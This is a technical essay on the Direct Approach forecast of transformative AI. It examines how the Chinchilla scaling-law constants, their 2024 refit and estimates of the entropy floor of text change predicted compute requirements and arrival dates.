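None of the listed changes affects A, B, α or β. The increase in spending growth looks like the largest change. Spending takes about 16 years to climb from $60 million to the central cap at the old midpoint of 63% a year, and about seven at the new 196%. With hardware growth unchanged, compute grows 2.7× a year under the old figure and 4.8× under the new one, which is close to the 5× that Epoch AI now measures.

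Hadshar ran the simulation with forecasts from participants in a 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks, some of them experts and some superforecasters (people picked for their record of accurate predictions). The superforecasters expected spending on the largest AI experiment to grow by only 6% to 11% a year and algorithms to improve by 0.09 to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. The median moved from 2036 to 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs and to 2052 with the experts' inputs. Spending growth was the biggest cause, closely followed by algorithmic progress. At the superforecasters' rates, two orders of magnitude would take about six years even before any cap applied, twice as long as under the default inputs of that time. The entropy floor therefore matters more to a forecaster who expects slow growth than to one who expects fast growth, even though both use the same scaling law.

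The growth rates don't explain all of the disagreement. Using the superforecasters' own inputs, the simulation produced a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave 3.75%, for a definition that required world output to grow more than 15% in a year.

### Changing the judge instead of the floor

Convergence Analysis tested the interactive page by changing its two most subjective inputs one at a time, starting from the version with a median of 2033. The medians come from random draws and change slightly each time. From the medians of the old and new input ranges, we can work out how far each test moved the central requirement before the adjustments:

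| Change | Requirement rises by (orders of magnitude) | Median date | Extra years per order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown factor from 6.6–433 to 5–100 | 2.5 | 2039 | 2.4 |
| k-performance ten times higher | 6.5 | 2057 | 3.7 |
| Slowdown factor from 6.6–433 to 2–5 | 8.0 | 2076 | 5.4 |

The ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Each order of magnitude added to the compute requirement delays arrival by more years when the date is already further out, as expected given the caps on spending and algorithms. The tests of the slowdown factor also narrowed its range. This removes many of the runs in which judges are easily fooled and the requirement is low, which accounts for part of the delay in those two rows.

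The smallest test is roughly equivalent to changing the floor by a tenth of a nat. Lowering the floor from 1.69 to 1.59 raises the requirement by two orders of magnitude, which would delay the median by about five years, to 2038, at the rate in the first row. That estimate is probably too high because of the narrowing. Even five years is small compared with the 43 years that came from assuming judges are only two to five times slower than ideal, a range the researchers did not find wildly implausible.

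The earliest median the simulation could produce was 2025, because the update on 10^25 operations removes the requirements that would have given earlier dates. A higher floor lowers the compute requirement, but because of this limit it can bring the median forward by only a few years in this simulation. A lower floor raises the requirement and has no such limit, and each order of magnitude it adds delays the median by more than the one before.

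## 2024: refitting the Chinchilla data and rerunning the forecast

Every date in the last section depends on constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. In April 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated them. Two of the four, Barnett and Besiroglu, had developed the Direct Approach, so they were checking an input to their own forecast. They found a higher entropy floor and steeper exponents, which together lower the compute requirement.

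### Reading the training runs off a chart

Besiroglu and colleagues could not get the original data, according to Convergence Analysis, so they reconstructed it from a chart in the 2022 paper. Each point on the chart is a training run. Its horizontal position shows the training compute, its vertical position shows the model size and its colour shows the loss. They converted the chart to a vector format, which stores coordinates and colours as numbers, and translated these numbers back into measurements. The colour scale covers losses from 2 to 5 in 256 steps, so they could recover a loss to within about 0.01 nats, or 0.015 at the top of the scale. The amount of training text can be calculated from compute and model size.

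Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs and left five of them out of their main fit. The five were in a column of points at about 10^19 operations, where some losses were up to 70% higher than those of runs with similar compute. Each had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, which at that compute means over two billion parameters and less than a billion tokens. The team could not explain the high losses and found the runs hard to fit with the formula. A poor fit is a weak reason to drop data, since the runs might show where the formula fails, but the team also published a fit that keeps all 245.

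The model sizes contain a small error. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication using the pdf* (The Shape of Code, 2024), a blogger extracted the points again from the PDF. The compute values matched the replication team's, but the sizes did not, because the vertical axis has no tick marks and the team had estimated where the middle of each label lay. The team replied that a reference line the blogger had taken for 40 billion parameters was at about 39.5 billion. A second chart confirmed this, but it explained only part of the mismatch. Correcting the remaining error changes the floor from 1.82 to 1.80 and α from 0.35 to 0.33, and leaves β at 0.37.

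### Problems with the published fit

Besiroglu and colleagues copied the 2022 fitting method. They fitted the logarithms of the predicted losses to those of the observed losses using the Huber loss, a penalty that is quadratic for tiny errors and linear for larger ones, so that a few odd runs don't dominate. Because an optimiser can settle on a poor solution near its starting point, they started it from 4,500 combinations of constants and kept the best result. To estimate standard errors, they refitted the formula to each of 4,000 random samples of 240 runs, drawn with repeats allowed.

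The constants fitted by Besiroglu and colleagues gave a smaller error than the published ones for 90% of the runs. The published fit was off by 0.05 on average, while reading the losses from the plot's colours could add an error of at most 0.015. They also tried moving the published floor until the average error was zero. The remaining errors were still much more spread out than in the refit, so a wrong floor was not the only problem.

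The published confidence intervals were also too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent for the best model size between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, which is fifty times wider. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so matching the published precision would take 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000, whereas the original study probably had between 400 and 500.

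They considered whether Hoffmann and colleagues had included losses recorded partway through training, which would have produced hundreds of thousands of values. But the 2022 paper describes the values as final losses, and successive losses from one run are strongly correlated. Even 1,000 values from each of 500 runs, with a correlation of 0.5 within a run, would provide only about as much information as 1,000 independent observations.

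The published constants also don't match the model DeepMind built. According to the replication, they imply that the best split of compute uses about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla used 20, in line with the study's other two methods. The refit constants give about 20. For Chinchilla's compute, they imply an optimum of 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, close to the 70 billion and 1.4 trillion DeepMind used.

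In a revised version of the replication, Besiroglu and colleagues report the original team's explanation that the optimiser stopped too early because the team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. An optimiser typically stops when its next step would improve the total by less than a fixed threshold, and dividing the total by several hundred can push useful improvements below that threshold. Mlodozeniec and Frei attribute the narrow intervals to the same fault. If the optimiser hardly moves, refitting to a different sample of runs gives nearly the same answer.

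The 2022 paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which made the published fit look worse. For training sets between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, the rounding raises the predicted loss by 0.03 to 0.08 nats, probably enough to account for much of the average error. The rounding also explains why the printed constants underestimate the best model size for Gopher's compute. With a β of 0.2849, the formula gives about 39 billion parameters, close to the 40 billion that Hoffmann and colleagues reported.

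### Three sets of constants

The table compares the published constants with the two refits, with standard errors in brackets. The last two rows apply each set to Chinchilla and to the Direct Approach's worked example, in which the model must be within 0.0044 nats of the floor:

| | Published in 2022 | Refit, five runs dropped | Refit, all runs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy floor *E* (nats per token) | 1.69 | 1.82 (0.03) | 1.89 (0.04) |
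| *A* | 406.4 | 482 (125) | 463 (145) |
| *B* | 410.7 | 2,085 (1,293) | 12,530 (61,557) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 (0.02) | 0.35 (0.02) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 (0.02) | 0.45 (0.05) |
| Compute exponent γ | 0.154 | 0.178 | 0.197 |
| Chinchilla's reducible loss (nats) | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Compute in the worked example (operations) | 10^35.1 | 10^32.5 | 10^31.0 |

Besiroglu and colleagues found that only *E* and β differ significantly from the published values. The new *B* is five times the old one, but its standard error is so large that the difference could be due to chance.

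We repeat the worked example with the same guesses about judges, and therefore the same target distance of 0.0044 nats, and change only the scaling law. Under the refit, the reducible loss would be 1 nat at about 1.8 × 10^19 operations, and 1/γ is 5.6 instead of 6.5, so the requirement is 1.8 × 10^19 / 0.0044^5.6, or about 10^32.5 operations. That is about 400 times fewer than before. The model would have about 2 × 10^15 parameters, half as many as before, and train on 2.3 × 10^16 tokens, 16,000 times Chinchilla's training set instead of more than three million times.

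The blogger's corrected constants give a requirement of 10^32.9. Rounding the exponents to two decimals can change the requirement by as much as correcting the axis error does, so that error hardly matters. The five dropped runs matter more. They are only 2% of the data, but keeping them raises the floor by 0.07 nats and lowers the requirement by another 1.5 orders of magnitude. The fit that keeps them, in the last column, is the least reliable. The replication prints an exponent of 0.512 for the best model size in this fit, although its α and β give 0.56. The main fit has the same 0.512, so the number was probably copied by mistake.

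Starting from Chinchilla's compute, a developer now has to halve the reducible loss 5.1 times instead of 5.8, and each halving takes 49 times the compute instead of 91. The two changes contribute about equally to the drop in required compute.

For an absolute loss target, the same refit has the opposite effect. A loss of 1.85 nats takes 10^24.9 operations under the published constants and 10^27.6 under the refit, a rise of 2.7 orders of magnitude, because the target is only 0.03 nats above the refitted floor. A target of 1.75 nats, which took 10^27.7 operations under the published constants, is below the refitted floor and can't be reached.

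### Replacing one constant at a time

It is tempting to credit the new floor with the lower requirement, but the Direct Approach's formula has no *E* in it. We can see where the change comes from by replacing the published constants with the refitted ones a few at a time. The last two columns give the loss that each mixture predicts for a run with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, well inside the range of the data, and for Chinchilla:

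| Constants replaced | Compute in the worked example | Predicted loss, small run | Predicted loss, Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^35.1 | 2.58 | 1.94 |
| *E* | 10^35.1 | 2.71 | 2.06 |
| *A* | 10^35.3 | 2.65 | 1.95 |
| α | 10^34.7 | 2.53 | 1.92 |
| *B* | 10^37.6 | 4.77 | 2.60 |
| β | 10^30.7 | 2.11 | 1.79 |
| *B* and β | 10^32.6 | 2.40 | 1.85 |
| *B*, β and *E* | 10^32.6 | 2.53 | 1.98 |
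| All five | 10^32.5 | 2.53 | 1.97 |

Replacing *E* alone leaves the requirement unchanged and makes both predicted losses too high. Replacing *B* alone raises the requirement by 2.5 orders of magnitude and the small run's predicted loss to 4.77 nats. Replacing β alone lowers the requirement by 4.4 orders of magnitude but makes the small run's predicted loss 0.4 nats too low. *B* and β determine the data term, *B* / D^β. The refit raises both, and the two changes largely offset each other over the range of the data, so changing only one produces a curve that contradicts the training runs.

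Nearly all of the fall in the requirement comes from replacing *B* and β together, which makes the data term steeper. With the old floor of 1.69, the new pair predicts losses about 0.13 nats too low for both the small run and Chinchilla. Raising the floor to 1.82 closes that gap. The floor therefore affects the forecast only through the fit. The steeper data term matches the observed losses only with a higher floor, but once the exponents are set, the forecast no longer depends on the floor.

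The separate effects of changing *A*, α, *B* and β add up to a fall of about 2.0 orders of magnitude, but changing all four together produces a fall of 2.6, because the effect of changing one constant depends on the values of the others.

### Constants that move together

In the main refit, most of the uncertainty in *B* is probably the uncertainty in β counted a second time, which the separate standard errors don't show. The standard error of *B* is 62% of its value, and that of β is 0.02. Raising β by 0.02 shrinks the data term by 39% at 50 billion tokens. To restore the term, *B* has to rise by 64%, which is close to its standard error.

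The floor depends on the exponents in a similar way. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that the model sizes printed in the 2022 paper differ from those given by a standard formula, by 7.4% on average and up to 15.2%. They used the replication's code to fit the scaling law to three versions of the sizes. None of the five constants changed significantly, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter.

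In one test, they then deliberately distorted the model sizes by adding the same number, from about −40 million to +40 million, to every model's parameter count. This greatly changes the count for the smallest model, which has 42 million parameters, but barely changes it for the largest, which has about 15 billion. As the added number rose, the fitted floor rose from 1.565 to 1.897 nats and α from 0.199 to 0.481, while *B* and β showed no trend. If β stays near 0.37, γ rises from about 0.13 to 0.21. The earlier rule relating γ to the floor gives 0.135 and 0.199.

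All of these fits used the same losses. Changing the parameter counts moved the estimated floor by a third of a nat, even though the unpredictability of the text can't depend on how parameters are counted. An error of 40 million parameters in every model is unrealistic, but smaller discrepancies are easy to produce. The smallest model's token embedding table has 32,168 × 512 entries, or 16.5 million, and earlier scaling studies disagreed about whether to count such tables.

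Schaeffer and colleagues describe the rise in the floor as gentle and conclude that the Chinchilla advice is robust. That is fair for a developer choosing a model size, since the floor doesn't affect the best split of compute between parameters and data. But in the Direct Approach, raising the floor by a third of a nat and refitting the exponents changes the compute estimate by more than six orders of magnitude.

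### Rerunning the notebook

The replication did not include a new forecast. In their summary of it, Besiroglu and colleagues wrote that many results relying on the old constants might need revision, and they listed their own upper bound on the compute needed to replace human researchers among the work affected. Convergence Analysis tested the effect in May 2024. Epoch's interactive page didn't let users edit the scaling law directly, so they copied the Python notebook that accompanies the Direct Approach and ran it with the old constants and then with the new ones:

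| | Published constants | Refit, five runs dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Median date of transformative AI | 2054 | 2044 |
| Probability by 2030 | 10% | 19% |
| Probability by 2050 | 43% | 62% |
| Probability by 2100 | 83% | 89% |
| Median compute required (operations) | 10^36 | 10^34 |

The refit adds 9 percentage points to the probability of arrival by 2030 and 19 by 2050, but only 6 by 2100, so it mostly brings forward arrivals that were already forecast for this century in the notebook. Convergence Analysis rounded the compute figures to whole orders of magnitude, so the fall in compute could be between one and three orders of magnitude, a range that includes the 2.6 in the worked example.

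They warn that the notebook and the interactive model don't match. With the old constants in both, the notebook's median was 2054 and the interactive page's was 2033, a gap of 21 years, which is twice the effect of the refit. They suspect the two use different guesses for the slowdown factor and the k-performance, and generate the compute requirements differently. They consider the interactive model the more faithful version of the Direct Approach, and offer the rerun only as a rough indication of how its forecast might shift.

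Ten years is also a long delay for a change of about two orders of magnitude in the requirement. In the central run of the last section, developers meet the old requirement of 10^35.1 in 2035 and the new one of 10^32.5 in 2031. The notebook's dates are later, when growth is probably slower, so the same change in the requirement shifts the date by more years.

Convergence Analysis also ran the notebook with the constants from all 245 runs, and report that this gives "much shorter timelines". The direction agrees with the worked example, but the size may be partly an artefact. The interactive model draws each constant from its own normal distribution. If the notebook does the same, using the standard errors that Convergence Analysis list, about 42% of the draws of *B* are negative, which would mean that models get worse as they train on more text. For the main refit, about 5% are negative.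 Sampling whole sets of constants from the replication's 4,000 refits would avoid this problem, because each set comes from a curve fitted to its own sample of runs.

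## 2024–2026: how precisely the floor can be measured

Forecasts like the Direct Approach need an entropy floor accurate to within about 0.1 nats, but the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues moved the floor by 0.13 nats without any new training runs. Researchers can get a value for the floor by extrapolating the losses of trained models, estimating the entropy of text directly, or measuring a model's KL divergence and subtracting it from the loss.

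### Extrapolating from training runs

A fitted floor depends on how sharply the loss curve bends. Write R for the reducible loss, and plot loss against the natural logarithm of compute. At any point the slope is −γR, and the curvature (the rate at which the slope changes) is γ²R. Dividing the square of the slope by the curvature leaves R, so

E = L − slope² / curvature

With the published Chinchilla constants, the loss at 10^20 operations is 2.60 nats, the slope is −0.140 and the curvature is 0.0216. The loss exceeds the floor by the slope squared divided by the curvature, which is 0.91 nats, so the floor is 1.69. Training runs determine the loss and the slope fairly well, but the curvature is harder to estimate because a gentle bend looks almost straight over a short range. Underestimating the curvature by 10% makes the estimated floor 0.1 nats too low.

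An error of that size is hard to see in the data. Two curves with floors of 1.69 and 1.79 that have the same loss and slope at 10^20 operations differ by at most about 0.014 nats between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 operations, the range of compute over which Hoffmann and colleagues compared model sizes. Real fits have larger errors than that. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, fitted a power law and an assumed floor to ten models from Pythia, a family of public research models, with a typical error of 0.0056 nats per byte, or about 0.026 per token.

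Runs closer to the floor would make the estimate more precise. At Chinchilla's compute the reducible loss is only 0.24 nats, so a 10% error in curvature would shift the estimated floor by 0.024 nats. But measuring the curvature there takes several runs of that size, and most scaling studies use much smaller models.

Besiroglu and colleagues got a standard error of only 0.03 by averaging over many runs. Averaging removes random noise but not errors that many runs share, such as those caused by training settings that suit small models better than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) subtracts an assumed floor from the loss and fits a power law to the rest. It names the choice of floor, the tuning of the runs and the dataset as the likely main sources of uncertainty in its extrapolations, ahead of the fitting procedure.

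Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also trained small models that read text one byte at a time, and fitted their losses under two assumed floors, 0.593 and 0.638 bits per byte, which differ by about 0.14 nats per token. When they used each fit to predict the losses of model sizes they had left out, the errors were 0.0290 and 0.0303 bits per byte. Letting the software pick any floor between 0 and 1.5 gave an error of 0.0304, which was no better. Since the two assumed floors predicted the losses almost equally well, these data can't tell us which one is right.

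Many studies train every model on the same number of tokens per parameter, so model size and data grow together. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) proved that such runs barely constrain the coefficients A and B separately when α and β are close. Quite different values fit the training runs equally well but give different predictions for models with another ratio. Of the 24 published designs they checked, 13 had too little variety in their ratios. The Chinchilla study had more than enough, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, so this fault probably doesn't explain the uncertainty in its floor. The proof does not cover the floor, *E*. With a single ratio and equal exponents, the law reduces to one power law plus *E*, so the floor must still be estimated from the bend in the curve.

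Researchers who only want to know how to allocate a compute budget have little reason to measure the floor precisely. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), for example, concentrates on how the best model size grows with compute. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes its main exponents from comparisons at fixed compute, which don't give an estimate of the floor, and uses a separate fit to get one.

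### A floor for each text and each recipe

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give one of the few recent estimates of the floor that include a range. They scored 28 groups of models from five families on the same 96 passages of web text from August 2026, chosen to reduce the chance that the models had trained on them. They fitted separate power laws for each family, with one floor shared by all five. The best fit was 0.317 nats per byte. Floors between 0.260 and 0.352 fitted nearly as well, with squared error within about 26% of the minimum.

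The top of that range is too high. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, a large public model, had a loss of 0.334 on the same passages, and a model that hasn't memorised a text can't achieve a loss below the text's entropy. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore cut the range off at 0.334. Even after the cut, the range is about 0.35 nats per token wide, which would correspond to roughly seven orders of magnitude of compute on the Chinchilla curve. They call it a sensitivity range rather than a 95% interval because the assumptions behind such an interval hold only loosely.

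An earlier estimate of the floor for C4, a cleaned collection of web pages from 2019, was 0.437 nats per byte, but the public model GLM-4.5-Base has a loss of 0.417 on C4 passages. The estimate was therefore at least 0.09 nats per token too high, unless the model had memorised some of the passages, which is possible for text that old.

The table converts these values at 4.7 bytes per token, the average for Pythia's tokenizer on the August 2026 passages:

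| Source of the floor | Text and context | Floor as reported | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | DeepMind's training mixture | 1.69 nats per token | 1.69 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Same mixture, reconstructed runs | 1.82 nats per token | 1.82 |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | Web text from August 2026, up to 1,024 tokens of context | 0.260–0.334 nats per byte | 1.22–1.57 |
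| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | Educational web text, up to 512 bytes of context | 0.593–0.638 bits per byte | 1.93–2.08 |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, earlier value | C4 web text | 0.437 nats per byte | 2.05 |

Only the first two rows estimate the same quantity. The others are floors for different text, estimated with different amounts of context, so the gap between 1.82 and 1.57 is not evidence that either is wrong.

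The choice of text makes a large difference to the measured loss, even within one genre. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues prepared the 2026 passages with cleaning rules like those of C4, and both samples are English web pages. Yet all five models they scored on both samples had a higher loss on C4, by 0.065 to 0.084 nats per byte, or 0.3 to 0.4 nats per token. They warn that a lower loss on one sample doesn't make that sample a better guide to the entropy of language.

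Changing the tokenizer has a smaller effect. On the 2026 passages, tokens average 4.70 bytes for Pythia, 4.79 for the Qwen models and 4.92 for the Delphi models, so a floor of 0.317 nats per byte equals 1.49, 1.52 and 1.56 nats per token respectively. The usual rule of four characters per token would give 1.27.

Training methods can also affect the fitted floor. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) fits a separate floor for every combination of task and learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the parameter updates are at each stage of training. If the floor depended only on the text, one per task would be enough.

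The estimated floor also depends on the choice of formula. Of the four scaling laws that Kricheli and colleagues analyse, the one from 2020 has no floor, and another puts the floor inside a power instead of adding it at the end. They also discuss Farseer, a 2025 law fitted to about 1,000 models, which includes a term for the interaction between size and data and reportedly extrapolates much better than the Chinchilla formula. If so, part of the Chinchilla floor may be making up for a missing term. But the quality of a fit does not always show which formula is better. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared a single power law in model size with a sum of two, and found similar errors on sizes left out of the fit.

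### The entropy of the text itself

Shannon's guessing experiments put the entropy of English between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. At four characters per token, that is 1.66 to 3.60 nats per token. This range spans 1.9 nats, about nineteen times as wide as the forecast needs. At the 4.8 characters per token that some modern tokenizers average on web text, the span is 2.3 nats.

Language models can improve on Shannon's upper figure, because a model's loss on fresh text is an upper bound on the text's entropy. The loss of 0.334 nats per byte on the 2026 passages is 0.48 bits per byte, already below Shannon's lower figure. This doesn't contradict his range, which describes different text and comes from subjects who saw far less context. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (De Giuli, 2026) gives about 1.3 bits per character for English with roughly 100 characters of context, while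 the model could see up to 1,024 tokens, or nearly 5,000 characters. For long contexts, then, models provide an upper bound, but there is no lower bound of similar quality.

*Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) examines how much context matters. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek ran four models, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, on long strings of real text and recorded the average code length at each position. Code length is the loss expressed as the number of bits a model would need to encode what comes next. For C4, they averaged over 30,000 strings per model. They measured context in characters so that tokenizer differences would not distort the comparison.

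Shannon thought the entropy levelled off at about 100 characters of context. At that length the models' code lengths are within his bounds, but they keep falling up to the longest contexts tested, around 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the four models agree almost perfectly, although different organisations trained them. The fourth, which Scheibner and colleagues trained on far less data, does slightly worse but follows the same pattern.

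The decline also depends on the kind of writing. Code lengths fall faster at long range on C4 than on Wikipedia. Poems are harder to predict and seem to reach a real plateau. Scheibner and colleagues checked the result without a model, by counting how often pairs of characters occur at a given distance. In C4, characters thousands of positions apart are still slightly correlated.

They consider the results consistent with Wolfgang Hilberg's 1990 conjecture that the entropy per character keeps shrinking towards zero as the context grows, although they measured a much slower decline than his data suggested. If he was right, the text has no fixed floor, only a floor for each context length. De Giuli's theory offers a reason to expect a slow decline. It treats a language as a typical draw from a large family of random grammars and, with some modelling assumptions, reproduces how code length falls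 with context.

A model's training loss is an average over every position in its context window. A floor fitted to models with one window length is therefore also an average over those positions, and a longer window lowers it by adding positions that are easier to predict. If each doubling of the context reduced the code length by just 0.01 bits per character, or 0.033 nats per token, a window eight times as long would lower the floor by 0.1 nats. The four models' windows range from 2,048 to 128,000 tokens, or about six doublings, which would lower the floor by 0.2 nats at the same rate.

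Barnett accepted that a limited context window could make the fitted floor differ from the entropy of English, and these measurements suggest that it does. The measured contexts are also short for his purpose. Epoch's staff required a median of 21,000 tokens, or about 100,000 characters, which is ten times the longest context that Scheibner and colleagues measured.

Lengthening the window probably also changes the rest of the scaling law. Scheibner and colleagues followed one model through training and found that its code length at short contexts quickly approached its final value, while its predictions at long contexts improved much more slowly. A longer window may therefore lower the floor and add reducible loss that takes more training to remove. Constants fitted at a short window would then understate the compute needed for long, coherent documents.

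The entropy of a model's predicted probabilities can be calculated without knowing the true distribution, but it doesn't show how close the model is to the entropy of the text. For three of the four models, it closely matched the code length at long contexts, which shows only that they are well calibrated on average. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a model that ignores the context and always predicts each token's overall frequency. It is perfectly calibrated, since a token it gives a 1% chance turns up 1% of the time, but it predicts poorly. They tested 45 public models and found that correcting the probabilities reduced the loss by less than 0.34%. The calibration error they could detect is therefore small, and the information that the models fail to extract from the context remains unmeasured.

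### Measuring the KL divergence

The remaining approach starts from a model's actual loss, which is easy to measure. Subtracting the model's KL divergence from that loss would give the entropy of the text without extrapolation, but computing the divergence requires the true probabilities, which nobody knows.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use a stronger model in place of the truth for some of their tests. For the Pythia models, the substitute has 30 billion parameters. The estimate depends on which substitute they choose, and the substitute's mistakes carry over into it.

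They also measure how much similar models disagree. Three Delphi models with 9.7 billion parameters, trained the same way from different random seeds, have an average loss of 0.446 nats per byte. Combining their predictions lowers the loss to 0.435. The combined loss can't be lower than the entropy, so the models' average reducible loss is at least the difference, about 0.05 nats per token. But if the floor is 0.334 nats per byte, the full reducible loss is about 0.55 nats per token. In that case, the three models share the other nine-tenths of their error, and comparing them can't reveal it.

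Human judges can compare a model's text with text by people, whose probabilities nobody needs to write down. Under the assumptions of the Direct Approach, a judge with slowdown factor *s* who needs *k* tokens to be 90% sure implies

KL = 1.758 · s / k

and the entropy of the text is the model's loss minus this amount. Suppose that judges catch Chinchilla, with its loss of 1.93 nats, after 388 tokens on average. With a slowdown of 53, the KL divergence is 0.24 and the entropy is 1.69. But the staff's guesses for the slowdown ran from 9.85 to 289, and over that range the implied entropy goes from 1.89 down to 0.62. To place it within a tenth of a nat, we would need to know the slowdown to within about 40%.

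Barnett and Besiroglu designed their word-by-word experiment with volunteers to measure the slowdown. Using it to measure the floor would be circular, because they calculate the ideal judge's performance from a KL divergence they treat as known, and calculating that divergence for human text requires knowing the floor.

One way to estimate the slowdown without assuming an entropy floor is to ask volunteers to tell two models apart. Both models' probabilities are available, so the ideal judge's performance can be calculated exactly and compared with the volunteers'. But telling two models apart may be a different skill from telling a model from a person.

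Another way is to have the same judges compare two models of different quality with human text. If the slowdown is the same for both, it cancels out. With losses L₁ and L₂, and k₁ and k₂ tokens needed to catch them,

E = (k₂L₂ − k₁L₁) / (k₂ − k₁)

where *E* is now the entropy of the text. Suppose that judges catch a model with a loss of 2.20 after 183 tokens and Chinchilla after 388. The formula gives (388 × 1.93 − 183 × 2.20) / 205, or 1.69. If the judges' average for Chinchilla is off by 10%, the answer moves by only 0.04 to 0.06 nats. A few hundred texts per model would probably be enough for that accuracy, which makes this a cheap experiment beside another set of training runs.

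The assumption of a constant slowdown is harder to satisfy. A better model's mistakes may be subtler, and Sempere doubted that one factor could describe every kind of mistake. If judges were 50% slower with Chinchilla than with the weaker model, relative to an ideal judge, the estimate would be about 0.12 nats too high. Adding a third model would reveal this problem, because the reciprocal of *k* should fall on a straight line when plotted against loss if the slowdown is constant. Researchers would also have to measure the losses on the same kind of writing that the judges read, with the same amount of context.

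If the experiment succeeds, forecasters will have an estimate of the entropy that doesn't depend on a fitted curve, and they could use it to check whether the fitted floor is the entropy of the text. When Barnett and Besiroglu proposed the experiment in 2023, they wrote that their method had not yet been tested empirically. The changes Epoch AI logged to its forecast up to January 2024 don't include a measured slowdown factor, and Convergence Analysis still had only guessed ranges to work with when it tested the forecast that May.

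## 2025–2026: loss-based forecasts against current models

The Chinchilla scaling law and its 2024 refit also predict how much text an existing model could write before a human judge recognized it as machine-written. The prediction depends on the model's training compute and a guess about how good the judge is at telling the difference.

### How long a current model should pass as human

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. With the published constants, a model trained on that much compute has a reducible loss of 0.085 nats. An ideal judge would need 21 tokens to be 90% sure who wrote the text, and a human judge 53 times slower would need about 1,100. With the refit constants, the reducible loss is 0.047 nats and the human judge would need about 2,000 tokens.

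Some leading models used much less. In *backslashN's Shortform*, forum user backslashN (2026) relayed a statement from the AI company Anthropic that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 operations, including training after pretraining. A reply noted that the claim covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest may be exceptions.

Raw compute also leaves out better algorithms. At the central rate in Epoch's simulation, 0.27 orders of magnitude a year, three years of progress since 2022 are worth 6.5 times the compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate a faster rate of about 3.5× a year, which comes to 43 times over three years. The table applies both rates to the largest run, with a slowdown of 53 throughout:

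| Training run | Reducible loss, published constants | Tokens needed | Reducible loss, refit | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's compute | 0.24 | 390 | 0.16 | 600 |
| 10^26 operations | 0.11 | 860 | 0.063 | 1,500 |
| 5 × 10^26 operations | 0.085 | 1,100 | 0.047 | 2,000 |
| The same, with algorithms 6.5 times better | 0.064 | 1,500 | 0.034 | 2,800 |
| The same, with algorithms 43 times better | 0.048 | 1,900 | 0.024 | 3,900 |

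Every entry is well short of the 21,000 tokens that Epoch's staff thought a transformative model would need, but the last row is fairly close to 5,600 tokens, the length of an average paper. Under the refit, reaching that length takes about 10^29.2 operations of effective compute, only eight times as much as the last row has.

The two fits differ by a factor of about 1.8 at the largest run, while the staff's slowdown guesses, which run from 9.85 to 289, differ by a factor of about 29. For 5 × 10^26 operations without better algorithms, that range gives 200 to 6,000 tokens under the published constants and 370 to 10,800 under the refit.

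The compute figures are also uncertain. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI estimates a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores, so those estimates can't be used to test whether compute predicts capability. The table also treats all compute as pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. If half of the largest run's compute went to later stages, the reducible loss would be 0.095 nats instead of 0.085 under the published constants. Counting better algorithms as extra compute assumes that they move a model along the same curve of loss against compute, but a new architecture that handles longer contexts could lower the entropy floor.

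### What detection studies can decide

People are good at spotting some AI text and bad at spotting other AI text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked readers to label 300 non-fiction articles as human or AI. The majority vote of five readers who often used language models for writing was wrong on one article. If their mistakes were independent, each reader was right about 93% of the time, close to the 90% confidence used in the k-performance formula.

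If an article has 800 words, or about 1,100 tokens, that length is an upper limit on the k-performance, because the readers saw the whole article and may have made up their minds in the first paragraph. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the refit predicts about 1,500 tokens at a slowdown of 53. We could match the readers by lowering the slowdown to 39 or less, or equally by assuming that the fitted floor is above the entropy of the text. If the floor were 0.05 nats too high, correcting it would reduce the refit's prediction for the largest run from 2,000 tokens to about 960. The study's results can't show whether the judges were sharper than assumed or the floor was wrong.

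*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) appears to show the opposite. Participants held five-minute text conversations with a person and a model at the same time, then said which was the person. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, 73% of the time. But five minutes of typing produces a few hundred tokens at most, so the result is compatible with every row of the table. The formula also assumes that judges err for lack of evidence, whereas a judge who prefers the model to the person is treating signs of the model as signs of the person, as Sempere suspected people would sometimes do.

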